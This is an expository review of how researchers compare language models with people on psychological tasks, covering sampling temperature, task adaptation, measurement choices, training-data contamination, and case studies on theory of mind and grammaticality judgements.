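# Comparing language models with people on psychological tasks: sample sizes, sampling temperature and the limits of behavioural equivalence

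## What a comparison between a language model and people involves

Since the early 2020s, researchers have given language models the tasks that psychologists give to people and compared the answers. A language model is a program that computes what text is likely to follow the text it is given; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The tasks come from across psychology: some are probability puzzles, some are choices between gambles, and many ask for a judgement that has no official answer, such as who deserves the blame when several people contributed to an accident. Early studies tested a single model on a dozen or so problems, whereas Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, tested 50 models on 258 published experiments.

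To understand a study that compares a language model with people, readers need some knowledge of how experiments on people work and how a language model produces an answer.

### How a psychological experiment works

An experimenter changes one thing, keeps the rest the same and measures what happens. The chapter *Design* in *Experimentology*, a methods textbook by Frank, Braginsky and colleagues (2023), describes Young and colleagues' study of moral judgement. Ten participants read stories about a woman, Grace, who puts a white powder in a friend's coffee. The stories differed in what Grace believed about the powder and in whether the friend came to harm. The participants rated Grace's action from 1 (forbidden) to 4 (permissible).

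Each version of the story is a *condition*, each individual story or question is an *item*, and the rating is the *measure*. An *effect* is the average rating in one condition minus the average in another. If the action's average rating were 3.4 when Grace's belief was innocent and 1.4 when it was not (invented figures), the effect of belief would be 2 points.

That subtraction removes whatever the two conditions have in common, such as the harshness of a group of raters. It removes this completely only if the same people serve in both conditions. Otherwise, part of the difference comes from which people happened to be in each condition, and according to the textbook, using different people requires two to eight times as many participants. Because the effect is a difference between conditions, a model can show the same effect as people even if all its scores are higher, and it can match their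 average score without showing any effect.

### How a language model answers

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete.

Suppose a question ends with an instruction to reply A or B, and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.70, "B" 0.25, and everything else, such as the "I" of "I would choose", the remaining 0.05. A *run* is a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. In 100 runs, about 70 replies will be A and about 25 will be B. These shares are the model's *response distribution*, and putting the same item to the model many times to obtain them is called *repeated sampling*. A reader who sees only one reply, a B, cannot tell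 that the model favours A by nearly three to one. The shares also depend on a setting called temperature. A higher temperature spreads the replies more evenly across the options, and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same model with the same probabilities answers A practically every time.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

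Published comparisons make three kinds of claim and do not always distinguish between them. *Ability* means the model can do the task. *Behavioural equivalence* means it gives the answers people give, including their mistakes. *Process equivalence* means it reaches those answers by the same steps, using the same kind of representations.

An invented task shows why one score cannot support all three. The question describes two jars of red and white balls and asks which gives the better chance of drawing a red one. The small jar has 1 red ball in 10. In the easy condition, the large jar has 12 red balls in 100, so it has both more red balls and a higher proportion of them. In the conflict condition, it has 8 in 100, so it still has more red balls but gives a lower chance of drawing one. Suppose that people choose correctly 95% of the time in the easy condition and 60% in the conflict condition,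 an effect of 35 percentage points, because the jar with more red balls tempts them. Two models then take the same test twice, once with the large jar always named first and later with the order reversed.

| Percentage correct (invented) | Easy, large jar first | Conflict, large jar first | Easy, small jar first | Conflict, small jar first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 60 | 95 | 60 |
| Model X | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
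| Model Y | 95 | 60 | 60 | 95 |

Model X has the ability, and more reliably than the people do. Showing that it has the ability requires an answer key, a chance level (here 50%) and some assurance that the items were not in the training data, but no human participants. However, Model X does not behave as people do, since it does not show the 35-point effect.

In the original order, Model Y matches people to the percentage point. This kind of evidence requires human answers to the same items but no answer key, so it can cover questions of blame as well as questions about jars. But Model Y matches people here because it favours whichever jar the question names first. It is right 95% of the time when the correct jar comes first and 60% when it comes second, and in the original wording the correct jar came second in every conflict item. Reversing the order leaves people's scores unchanged but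 changes Model Y's effect from 35 points to minus 35.

A new condition in which the two explanations predicted different answers revealed the difference in process. Strictly speaking, the reversal also ended the match in behaviour, which had held for only one set of questions. If Model Y had passed, the result would have ruled out one rival explanation but not the others.

Real data also show that a model can become more able while behaving less like people. To make a chatbot, developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then adapt it to follow instructions or reason towards correct answers, which is called *post-training*. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled the responses of 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the answer that each person chose. In almost every pairing,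 the post-trained model predicted people's answers less well than its own base model. The average gaps were small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but in the Qwen family they grew from one generation to the next. Binz and colleagues suggest that training towards correct answers may overwrite the heuristics and biases that a base model picks up from human text. However, a model that researchers had fine-tuned on human experimental data moved closer to people, even on tasks outside its training set.

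Wu and colleagues also found that newer models fit human judgements better than older ones, but that this fit improved much more slowly than performance on tests of mathematics and coding. On text experiments, the best model reached an R² of 0.59 with people's average answers (R² is the squared correlation, and 1 is a perfect fit). One half of the human sample predicted the other half with an R² of 0.93.

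### Where the practice came from

Much of the current practice goes back to *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022), a preprint published in a journal in 2023. Binz and Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve classic problems at temperature zero. It solved six, and on the other six it made the mistake that people commonly make. For instance, given a description of Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, it rated "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller", which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

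GPT-3 gave human-like answers to all twelve problems, but Binz and Schulz did not accept this as strong evidence. The problems are famous, so they were probably in GPT-3's training data, and small changes to them disrupted its answers. One problem shows four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, and asks which to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, but when the experimenters listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K.

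They therefore turned to tasks that a program could generate afresh. In one, the player sees four results from two slot-machine-like options and then makes either one free choice or six. The measure of performance is *regret*, the expected reward lost by not taking the better option. With one free choice, GPT-3's regret did not differ significantly from people's (p = .97), and over the whole experiment its regret was lower (2.72 against 3.24). People with six choices ahead of them tend to try the option they know less about, because what they learn can improve their later choices. GPT-3 showed no sign of this. It favoured the option it had already seen more often, which Binz and Schulz attribute partly to training on next-word prediction, where a recent phrase is likely to recur. GPT-3 therefore reached a human-level score in the short games without the exploration strategy that people use.

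Other studies looked for cognitive effects instead of measuring correctness. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-3 shows several effects known from people, including the distance effect (numbers far apart are easier to compare than close ones), but not anchoring (a later estimate shifts towards an earlier number).

By then the developmental psychologist Michael Frank, first author of the textbook above, was arguing that the field needed methods from developmental psychology. Researchers who study infants and young children also have to interpret behaviour without a reliable account of what lies behind it, and *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023) proposed borrowing the techniques they developed for that problem. In a thread that April, Frank (2023) wrote that a single output from a model is like one measurement of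 one person, so a claim about a model needs dozens of outputs and dozens of items "at a bare minimum", along with several prompts, a reason to think the task measures the ability in question, and a control condition.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up Frank's comparison in a 2025 conference keynote. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on the keynote, gives a good example. Mitchell's group gave people and models puzzles about coloured grids and asked for both the solution and the rule. When the solution was right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and models about 70%. People and models may not have used the rules they stated, but accuracy alone would not have shown this difference between them.

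Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, drew advice of this sort together into 14 considerations, half on design and half on interpretation. Many of them protect claims of ability. Researchers should:

- find out what the model may have learned about the test in training
- avoid famous items and light rewordings of them
- check the quality of items that crowd workers or programs wrote
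- think of other strategies that would produce right answers
- add controls that would expose those strategies
- see whether success carries over to other tests of the same ability
- verify any scoring done by another language model

For comparisons with people, Ivanova asks researchers to use similar testing conditions, collect human data on exactly the same items, consider how a prompt's language, dialect and punctuation affect the model, and state clearly which human population is the reference. Equal success does not imply that the model and people use the same method, but error patterns, new tasks and internal representations can help show whether they do. Ivanova also advises researchers to report the settings in full and not to jump to conclusions from a single study.

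Ivanova's example, the Winograd Schema Challenge, shows how long a claim of ability can last on bad evidence. The challenge asks what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." By 2020 models scored over 90%. Elazar and colleagues then removed the first half of each sentence, and with it the information needed to work out the answer. Models still chose the right noun more often than chance, so their scores depended partly on associations between words.

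The 14 considerations give little guidance on how many times to run the model or which statistic to use to measure agreement, though both choices decide many results.

### Comparing models with people, and replacing people with models

Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, pointed out that the same experiment can support different kinds of inference. A researcher may draw conclusions about the model, about human cognition (for example, that statistical learning from text is enough to produce a certain skill), or about how people would respond. The last of these, "silicon sampling", uses models in place of human participants.

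A comparison between a language model and people uses answers from both. Replacing people with a model is useful only where the human answers are missing, so it also assumes that a match found in one study will hold in another. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that no amount of matching on earlier studies can guarantee this. They cite a study of 156 published experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Where people had shown no significant effect, however, models produced one in up to 83% of cases. Both figures are maxima and may belong to different models. If one model had both, it would be about as likely to produce a significant result when people show no effect as when they show one, so a researcher could learn almost nothing from that result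 about whether people show the effect.

Simulated answers also have more modest uses. Hullman and colleagues favour combining them with answers from a smaller human sample and correcting statistically for the difference between the two. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated answers to early drafts of a study as evidence about the questions that people will later answer.

### The decisions, in order

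Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, divide a comparison into three stages: adapting the task, linking the model's output to a human measure, and comparing the two. In practice each stage contains several choices, and a researcher has to settle what the study is for before making any of them:

1. Which claim to test (ability, behavioural equivalence or process equivalence), for which model and which group of people.
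2. How to put the task to both, including instructions, examples and the order of the options.
3. What counts as the model's answer: the text it produces, or the probability it gives to each option.
4. Which temperature and other model options to set.
5. How many runs, items and people to collect, and what to count as one independent observation.
6. Whether to treat variation between runs as comparable with variation between people.
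7. Which statistic will measure agreement, and what benchmark it has to meet.
8. Which further condition would separate the supposed process from a rival that gives the same answers.

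## Giving people and models the same task

In an experiment on people, participants read instructions, often do practice trials, see the items in a particular order, and answer by pressing a key or moving a slider, sometimes under a time limit. A researcher who gives the experiment to a language model has to decide how to handle each of these features. *Literal sameness* means that the model receives the same words and materials as the people. *Functional sameness* means that the task makes the same demands on both, so that both understand what to do and have the same information when they answer. Often one version of a task meets both standards. When none does, the researcher's choice between them can determine whether people or models perform better.

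### Instructions and practice

The original wording of the instructions is the best starting point, because rewording can change the answers. But some parts, such as "press the left arrow key", mean nothing to a program that only reads and writes text. For those parts, it is fairer to match the function than the wording, so a researcher should replace them with instructions that serve the same purpose and leave the rest unchanged. If the researcher adds an explanation to help the model, the people should get it too.

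With practice, literal sameness is rarely possible and functional sameness matters a great deal. A dispute about nested sentences shows why.

An English verb agrees with its subject even when other words come between them. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, a 2020 study by the neuroscientist Yair Lakretz and colleagues, gives the example "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers". "Know" agrees with "boys", and inside that pair "watches" agrees with "father". The language models in the study were recurrent networks, an older kind that reads one word at a time. They handled the outer pair but had trouble with the inner one.

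In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021) then tested four Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. When the inner subject was close to its verb, the models were almost always right and did better than people had. When three words such as "under the tree" separated the two, the models fell from near-perfect to below chance. Chance was 50% because there were two verb forms to choose from, so the models picked the wrong form more often than the right one. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that Transformers fall short in recursive processing, which many linguists consider a hallmark of human language.

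But according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the people had received substantial training before being tested, with examples, instructions and feedback. The models had received none of this. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, raised this objection in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). He gave large models a short prompt of examples before the test sentences, with much less material than the human training, and they did better than the people had. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found signs that people had initially done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

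A prompt containing examples serves the same purpose as the human training, which is enough to undermine the original contrast between models and humans. The model is at a disadvantage because it gets no feedback, but it has the advantage that the examples remain available while it answers. The 2021 result therefore shows only how those models handle rare sentences when nothing in the text prepares them.

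Psychologists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, the way it shows on one occasion under particular conditions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to models and gives uneven practice as an example of an unfair comparison. A claim that models lack a capacity people have is about competence, so both people and models need the chance to learn the task. A researcher interested in untrained behaviour can instead make the comparison fair by giving people no practice either.

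### Response options

For a claim of behavioural equivalence, people and models should have the same response options, because a rating from 1 to 4 is hard to compare with a paragraph of opinion. Small substitutions do no harm. For example, in *CogBattery*, a set of 13 human tasks adapted for 54 models, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the two keys of a memory task with the words MATCH and NO MATCH.

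Giving people and models identical options can be an unfair test of ability, because using the options takes a separate skill. Developmental psychologists use the term *task demands* for difficulties that a task adds beyond the ability it is meant to test. For example, a child may understand a story but fail because the question is confusing. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to do with younger children.

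They tested 13 open base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters on four abilities, using a low-demand and a high-demand version of each task. For grammar, the low-demand version compared the probabilities that a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the high-demand version, a prompt showed both sentences and asked which was more grammatical, 1 or 2. For word prediction, the low-demand version measured the probability of a passage's real last word, and the high-demand version measured it after an explicit question about what came next. In the two reasoning tasks, the low-demand version used the model's probabilities to choose among listed answers, while the high-demand version required the model to write the answer itself. In one item, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting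 answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50.

For the tasks scored right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two versions in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion correct. Log odds allow for the way percentage gaps narrow as scores approach 100%. Suppose a small model scores 70% on the easy-to-answer version and 52% on the other, and a large model scores 95% and 92% (invented figures). The gap is 18 percentage points for the small model and 3 for the large one, but in log odds it falls only from 0.77 to 0.50.

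The gap tended to shrink with model size in all four tasks, though the trend was not significant for coat-and-chair reasoning and the gap hardly shrank in one model family, Pythia. It also shrank across ten training snapshots of a single model, OLMo 7B, which showed ability earlier on the low-demand versions.

Part of this may come from guessing. A model that understands nothing will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it, so the weakest models could show a large gap in the reasoning tasks without any hidden ability. This objection doesn't apply to the grammar task, because both versions offer two choices. But the evidence there is weaker, because the link between size and gap only just reached significance (p = .046), and the Pythia and OLMo models were close to chance on the high-demand version at every size.

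Hu and Frank also distinguish a test's demands from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the same sums in a story adds demands. Lowering the demands therefore doesn't have to make a test more lenient. When a small model fails a question that people pass, the failure is weak evidence about its competence until someone has tested the model on a version with lower demands.

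### Order, visible history and time limits

Item order is the simplest thing to match, and it is usually fair to give people and models the same order. For several tasks, Hou and colleagues reused the exact sequences that human participants had seen. If every participant had a different random order, the model should get many orders too, since otherwise its score depends on a single random order. Matching the order cannot equalise how much people and models retain from earlier items.

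The *n-back* task, which psychologists use to study working memory, illustrates this clearly. In the 2-back version, letters appear one at a time, and for each letter the participant says whether it matches the one two steps back. After G, V, G the answer is yes. Each letter disappears before the next one appears, so the participant has to hold two letters in mind, compare the new one with the older of them, and update the pair.

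In CogBattery, the model instead reads a numbered list such as "1:G 2:V 3:g" and is told to ignore capitalisation. All the earlier letters stay in the text, along with the model's own answers. At letter 20, it has to find letter 18 and compare the two. It may still get this wrong, but it can look up the letters that a person would have to remember.

Hiding the earlier letters would not fix this. A model that received only the current letter in a fresh session would have no information about the previous ones and could only guess. Human memory lies between full access to the earlier letters and none, and no simple edit to the prompt reproduces it. Giving people the written list too would make the comparison fair, but the task would no longer test anyone's memory. The two standards therefore conflict here, because presenting the same letters in the same order does not create the same need to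 remember them. Functional sameness is the fairer standard for a claim about memory, and a text version like this one does not meet it. For this reason, Hou and colleagues warn that their digit-span scores, on which models beat people at repeating nine-digit lists, do not estimate memory capacity.

Low scores are just as ambiguous. Gong and colleagues interpreted GPT-3.5's decline on 2-back and 3-back as a human-like limit on working memory. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, questioned this interpretation because a model may also do badly if it has not understood the task. A model that compared every letter with the one just before it would fail 2-back even if it had perfect access to the whole list.

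Time limits have no exact equivalent for language models, because a model's reply speed depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using it. A deadline limits how long people can think, so the closest equivalent is a cap on the number of tokens a model may write before it answers, but nobody knows how to convert seconds into tokens. CogBattery drops the deadlines. It also changes the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in and ignore the word itself. Its version replaces the ink with a written label and does not measure reaction times. Where the human scores come from a timed task, the cleanest solution is to collect new ones without a time limit.

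### One specification for people and models

Most human data come from experiments that other laboratories built in their own software, and converting each one into a prompt can accidentally change the task. Wu and colleagues try to prevent this in CogGym by describing each experiment once, in a structured file. The file contains the instructions, any practice trials and comprehension questions, the order of events, the text or pictures in each trial, and the form of each answer. Software turns the file into a web page for people and a prompt for models. A slider on the web page becomes a line of text in the prompt, such as "0=Not at all, 100=Completely", with a request for a number. The human and model answers carry the same label, so researchers can match them without writing scoring code for each experiment.

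An AI agent drafts the file from the paper and the original materials. A researcher then compares the draft with the original experiment side by side and sends back corrections until they match, which takes about an hour on average. Further checks cover ten features, including trial order, practice and timing. CogGym's team also asked the original researchers whether any change in presentation could affect how participants behave. The team tested the conversions by having 521 new participants take 15 of the experiments, and their average answers agreed well with the original ones (R² = 0.84).

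That result supports the web version, but it cannot show that the prompt makes the same demands on a model as the web page makes on a person, and some differences remain. The prompt begins by telling the model that it is a participant in a cognitive science experiment, and it asks for a short explanation with each answer, in a fixed data format. It also presents the instructions with a single trial, whereas a person works through a series and can compare each case with the one before. A shared specification is a very good way to keep the task literally the same for people and models, but whether the task is functionally the same depends on the experiment.

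### A theory-of-mind study and its referees

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with 250 people on five tests of this ability. Its follow-up experiments included another 1,657 people.

People and models read the same short stories and typed answers in their own words. Strachan and colleagues sometimes changed the human test so that the procedures matched. In the original hinting task, which asks what someone means by an indirect remark, the examiner asks a further question if the first answer is incomplete. They dropped the further question for everyone. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, each containing every item in the test. A referee asked why they had not used a new chat for every question.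 Strachan and colleagues replied that psychologists had validated the tests as wholes, but in later experiments they used single questions for both people and models. The referee's concern was reasonable, because GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on early irony items than on later ones.

Four of the five tests had already been published, so Strachan and colleagues wrote new items with the same logic and different details. GPT-4 did no worse on the new items. The researchers concede that this is weak evidence for two of the tests, because the new stories follow the old pattern so closely that the same shortcut would work on both old and new stories.

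The people and the models all did almost perfectly on the false-belief test, which asks where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was away. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hinting and "strange stories", where the task is to explain why a character says something untrue. It scored lower than people on faux pas. Llama 2 scored lower than people on irony, hinting and strange stories, but got a perfect score on faux pas in all but one chat.

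In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The answer scored as correct is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not make this clear. The GPT models answered that the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models had not inferred what Lisa probably knew, they had inferred several possibilities but could not rank them, or they had ranked one as most likely but did not commit to it. To test these explanations, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 then gave the expected answer every time, which fits the third explanation.

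In every story the right answer was that the speaker did not know, so a model that always said so would get full marks without using the story. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one story, Michael, who was awkward and wrote poetry at school, meets a former classmate, Amanda, at a reunion. In the first version, she tells him about an awkward poet from her class and says she hopes he has not come, which suggests that she has not recognised Michael. In the second, she asks where the bar is, which gives no clue. In the third, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she has recognised him.

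| Version of the story | What the remark suggests | Shift in answers compared with the neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | The speaker does not know | People, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all moved towards "didn't know" |
| Knowledge implied | The speaker knows | People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 moved towards "knew"; Llama 2 showed no significant shift |

The follow-up showed that GPT-4, which had scored worse than people on the faux pas test, was using the information in the stories, and that Llama 2's better-than-human score probably came largely from a tendency to attribute ignorance. GPT-4 still behaved differently from people. On the neutral stories, it declined to choose in 42 of 90 answers, while people did so in 28 of 303.

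Much of this came out of exchanges with the referees, which Nature Human Behaviour published as *Peer Review Information*. One referee agreed with GPT-4 that a different story seemed to leave it unclear whether Uncle Tom knew that a pie was an apple pie. Strachan and colleagues found that only 78% of people had given the answer scored as correct for that story, against 92% for the one about the curtains, and they used the curtains story as their printed example. The "correct" answer to such an item depends largely on what most people say, so a model that withholds judgement may be departing from a convention rather than making a reasoning error.

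Another referee asked GPT-4 whether someone in "the story" had said something they should not have, but gave it no story. The answer was nearly always yes. Strachan and colleagues replied that they had scored only the question about the speaker's knowledge, to which the right answer was no. But they accepted the wider concern about bias and ran the three-version experiment to address it.

The same referee objected that the new false-belief stories were still the old story with different objects, and offered one in which Beth moves Anna's concert tickets after Anna has come back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the old place. Strachan and colleagues then tested models and 757 people on altered stories by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, for example with transparent containers. The models did poorly, but people also failed half of the alterations. Earlier critics had assumed that people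 would find them trivial. The referee replied that if a machine is said to multiply but fails new sums, the fact that people get sums wrong too does not defend the claim, and one has to ask whether they go wrong in the same way. The referee was right on this point, because human failures cast doubt on the items but are not evidence that the model has the ability. The journal published the paper without the referee's agreement.

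### Items seen in training

The referee's objections stemmed from *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data. A child who works out 241 × 3,728 probably knows how to multiply, but a model whose training data contain the answer 10,000 times may only be repeating it.

Contamination can make a model seem either less or more like people than it is. A model trained on the correct solutions may avoid the mistakes people make, and one trained on the published results may reproduce the human averages. New items help, but the false-belief stories show that the items also need a new structure.

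Wu and colleagues looked for contamination by asking models to name the source of an experiment from memory. The test covered 175 experiments from 59 papers. Each request included the instructions and questions with up to 40 example trials, but not the title, the authors or the human answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 experiments (17%), Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, almost never gave the exact title.

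They then tested whether models fit human answers better on the experiments they recognised. They scored each title by the share of characters that would not need editing to make it correct, and correlated these scores with the fit. The correlation was 0.108 (p = .184) for Gemini 3.1 Pro and similar for the other two models, and none of the three was significant.

This makes it unlikely that recognition explains most of the fit, but it could still explain a smaller part. The reported correlation and p-value imply about 150 experiments and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.26. Many of the experiments come from the same papers, so the uncertainty is probably larger than this interval suggests. The title score also adds noise, because a wrong title earns some credit for letters it happens to share with the right one.

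Recalling a title is also a poor measure of exposure. A model may have been trained on the stimuli in a data repository, or the findings in a review article, without being able to name the paper. Wu and colleagues ran the test only once, and it did not cover the video experiments.

Such a test would also not detect training on the same *kind* of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes this from training on leaked test items and does not treat it as malpractice. Developers increasingly include material relevant to common tests in a model's early training, so one family of models can seem better than another because it was trained on more of this material. The proposed remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before testing, which is Lampinen's remedy on a much larger scale. This makes comparisons between models fairer,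 but not comparisons with people, who cannot work through as many examples before an experiment.

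## Choosing what counts as the model's answer

A person in an experiment answers by pressing a key, but with a language model the researcher has to choose what to record as the answer. Suppose again that a model gives "A" a probability of 0.70, "B" 0.25 and everything else 0.05. A researcher who reads the probabilities would divide each of the first two by their sum and report 74% for A and 26% for B. A researcher who takes one reply at temperature zero would report A. If the reply is free text, the researcher has to decide how to score one that begins "I would choose" and ends with "but it depends". And if the researcher asks how 100 people would divide, the model might write 55 and 45, because the question is now about how people would answer.

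| What the researcher records | What it measures | Possible with closed models? | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of each option or sentence | How strongly the model favours one text over another | Only if the provider releases the probabilities | Ability; behavioural equivalence if the probabilities match the shares of people who chose each option |
| A forced choice | Which option the model picks under particular settings | Yes | Ability, and behavioural equivalence if people had the same options |
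| Free text, which someone then codes | What the model writes when nobody restricts the answer | Yes | The same two, if one set of coding rules covers people and models |
| A stated distribution | The model's estimate of how a group would divide | Yes | The ability to predict people |

No row mentions process equivalence, because all four measures record only outputs.

The choice affects the results even when the items stay the same. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) used a test of interpreting what speakers mean to compare scoring methods based on free answers, forced choices and ratings, three formats that psychologists use with people. Predictions for individual items changed with the scoring method, both within one model and across models.

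### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 make a sentence with a probability of 0.01. These products become tiny as sentences get longer, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The negative logarithm of a probability is called *surprisal*, and a less likely sentence has a higher surprisal.

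Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this direct measure with asking the model questions about language, which they call *metalinguistic*. Hu and Frank later used the same contrast to vary task demands. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the direct test compares the probabilities of "are" and "is", while the metalinguistic question is which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled such questions perfectly would give the same probabilities in both tests.

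They tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 family, with the direct measure and three wordings of the question. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a plausible and an implausible last word ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judge a sentence by itself, and compare two sentences. The direct measure nearly always gave the best score. Models that did better than chance judged grammar more accurately when the prompt showed both sentences. The two kinds of measurement correlated more weakly when the task and its prompt were less like plain word prediction.

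The direct measure had a built-in advantage in the first task, because the score was the probability of the real next word, which is what that measure reads. The grammar tasks are better evidence because their right answers came from existing test sets.

Hu and Levy suggest that a model's sentence probabilities correspond to its competence and its replies to its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that models have no gap between the two. In his view, a person who makes a slip can correct it given more time, but a model's weights and the preceding text determine its probabilities, so a failure shows that it lacks the knowledge. Hu and Levy point out that models do recover from failures when the prompt includes examples, or when they can write out their reasoning before answering. A wrong answer to a metalinguistic question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge,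 though researchers still need to collect its answers if they are studying how it responds to questions.

The direct measure requires access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can compute the probability of any sentence under an open-weight model, but the provider of a closed model decides which probabilities to return. OpenAI stopped returning the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper in 2023. A provider may still return probabilities for the model's next token. These are enough for a question with lettered options, but not for scoring a sentence the researcher has written.

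### A dispute about grammar

The best-documented argument over these measures concerns models from 2022 and 2023 that have since been superseded. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 ("davinci2" and "davinci3"), and an early ChatGPT. They chose eight grammatical phenomena, such as adverb order and nested clauses, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They gave each model all 80 sentences ten times, in random order, with the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", and coded the resulting 800 answers per model as yes or no.

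They also tested 80 people. They split the 80 sentences into eight lists of ten, one for each phenomenon, and gave each list to ten people. Each person judged every sentence on their list ten times, pressing C for correct or N for not correct, with ten attention checks mixed in. The median session took about nine minutes.

The models got 57% of their answers right overall, and 75% of all their answers were yes. Half of the sentences were grammatical, so the scores on each kind of sentence follow from the first two columns here:

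| Model | "Yes" answers | Correct overall | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60% | 59% | 69% | 49% |
| davinci3 | 89% | 56% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57% | 82% | 32% |

On grammatical sentences, people and models did not differ significantly. On ungrammatical ones, people did far better.

A bias towards yes can hide some ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Davinci3 accepted 95% of the grammatical sentences and 83% of the ungrammatical ones, so it did distinguish them somewhat. To separate this ability from bias, Dentella and colleagues calculated *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of grammatical sentences that a model accepts, *F* is the share of ungrammatical ones, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model scores 0 if it accepts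 both kinds equally often. Davinci3 scored about 0.63, which corresponds to 62% correct for a model with no bias, so bias alone does not explain the low scores.

### Instability and temperature

Dentella and colleagues also measured how often the answers to a repeated sentence changed. An *oscillation* is an answer that differs from the previous answer to the same sentence. A *deviation* is an answer that differs from the one the model gave more often. Their example sequences show why they wanted both:

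| Ten answers to one sentence | Oscillations | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| YYYYYYYYYN | 1 | 1 |
| YYYYNYYYYY | 2 | 1 |
| YYYYYNNNNN | 1 | 5 |
| YNYNYNYNYN | 9 | 5 |

The models averaged 1.84 deviations in ten answers. In the least stable case, davinci2 on ungrammatical sentences, one answer did not predict the next. People answered more consistently than the models on ungrammatical sentences, but the difference was not significant on grammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had no consistent strategy, right or wrong, for the task.

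But both measures depend on temperature. The models ran on default settings, which sample at random from the possible answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for some sentence and the runs are independent. The chance that two successive answers differ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so ten answers will contain 3.8 oscillations on average, and about 2.9 deviations. With *greedy decoding* (temperature zero), both numbers fall to zero or close to it, even though the probability of "yes" is still 0.7.

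Greedy decoding would not have fixed the low accuracy, however. If the sentence in this example is ungrammatical, the model is right 30% of the time with sampling and never with greedy decoding. Dentella and colleagues ran a similar analysis, keeping only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence. The share of yes answers rose from 75% to 85%. Davinci3 then got every grammatical sentence right, and overall the models did worse on the ungrammatical ones. The settings therefore largely explain the instability but not the low accuracy, which comes from the models themselves.

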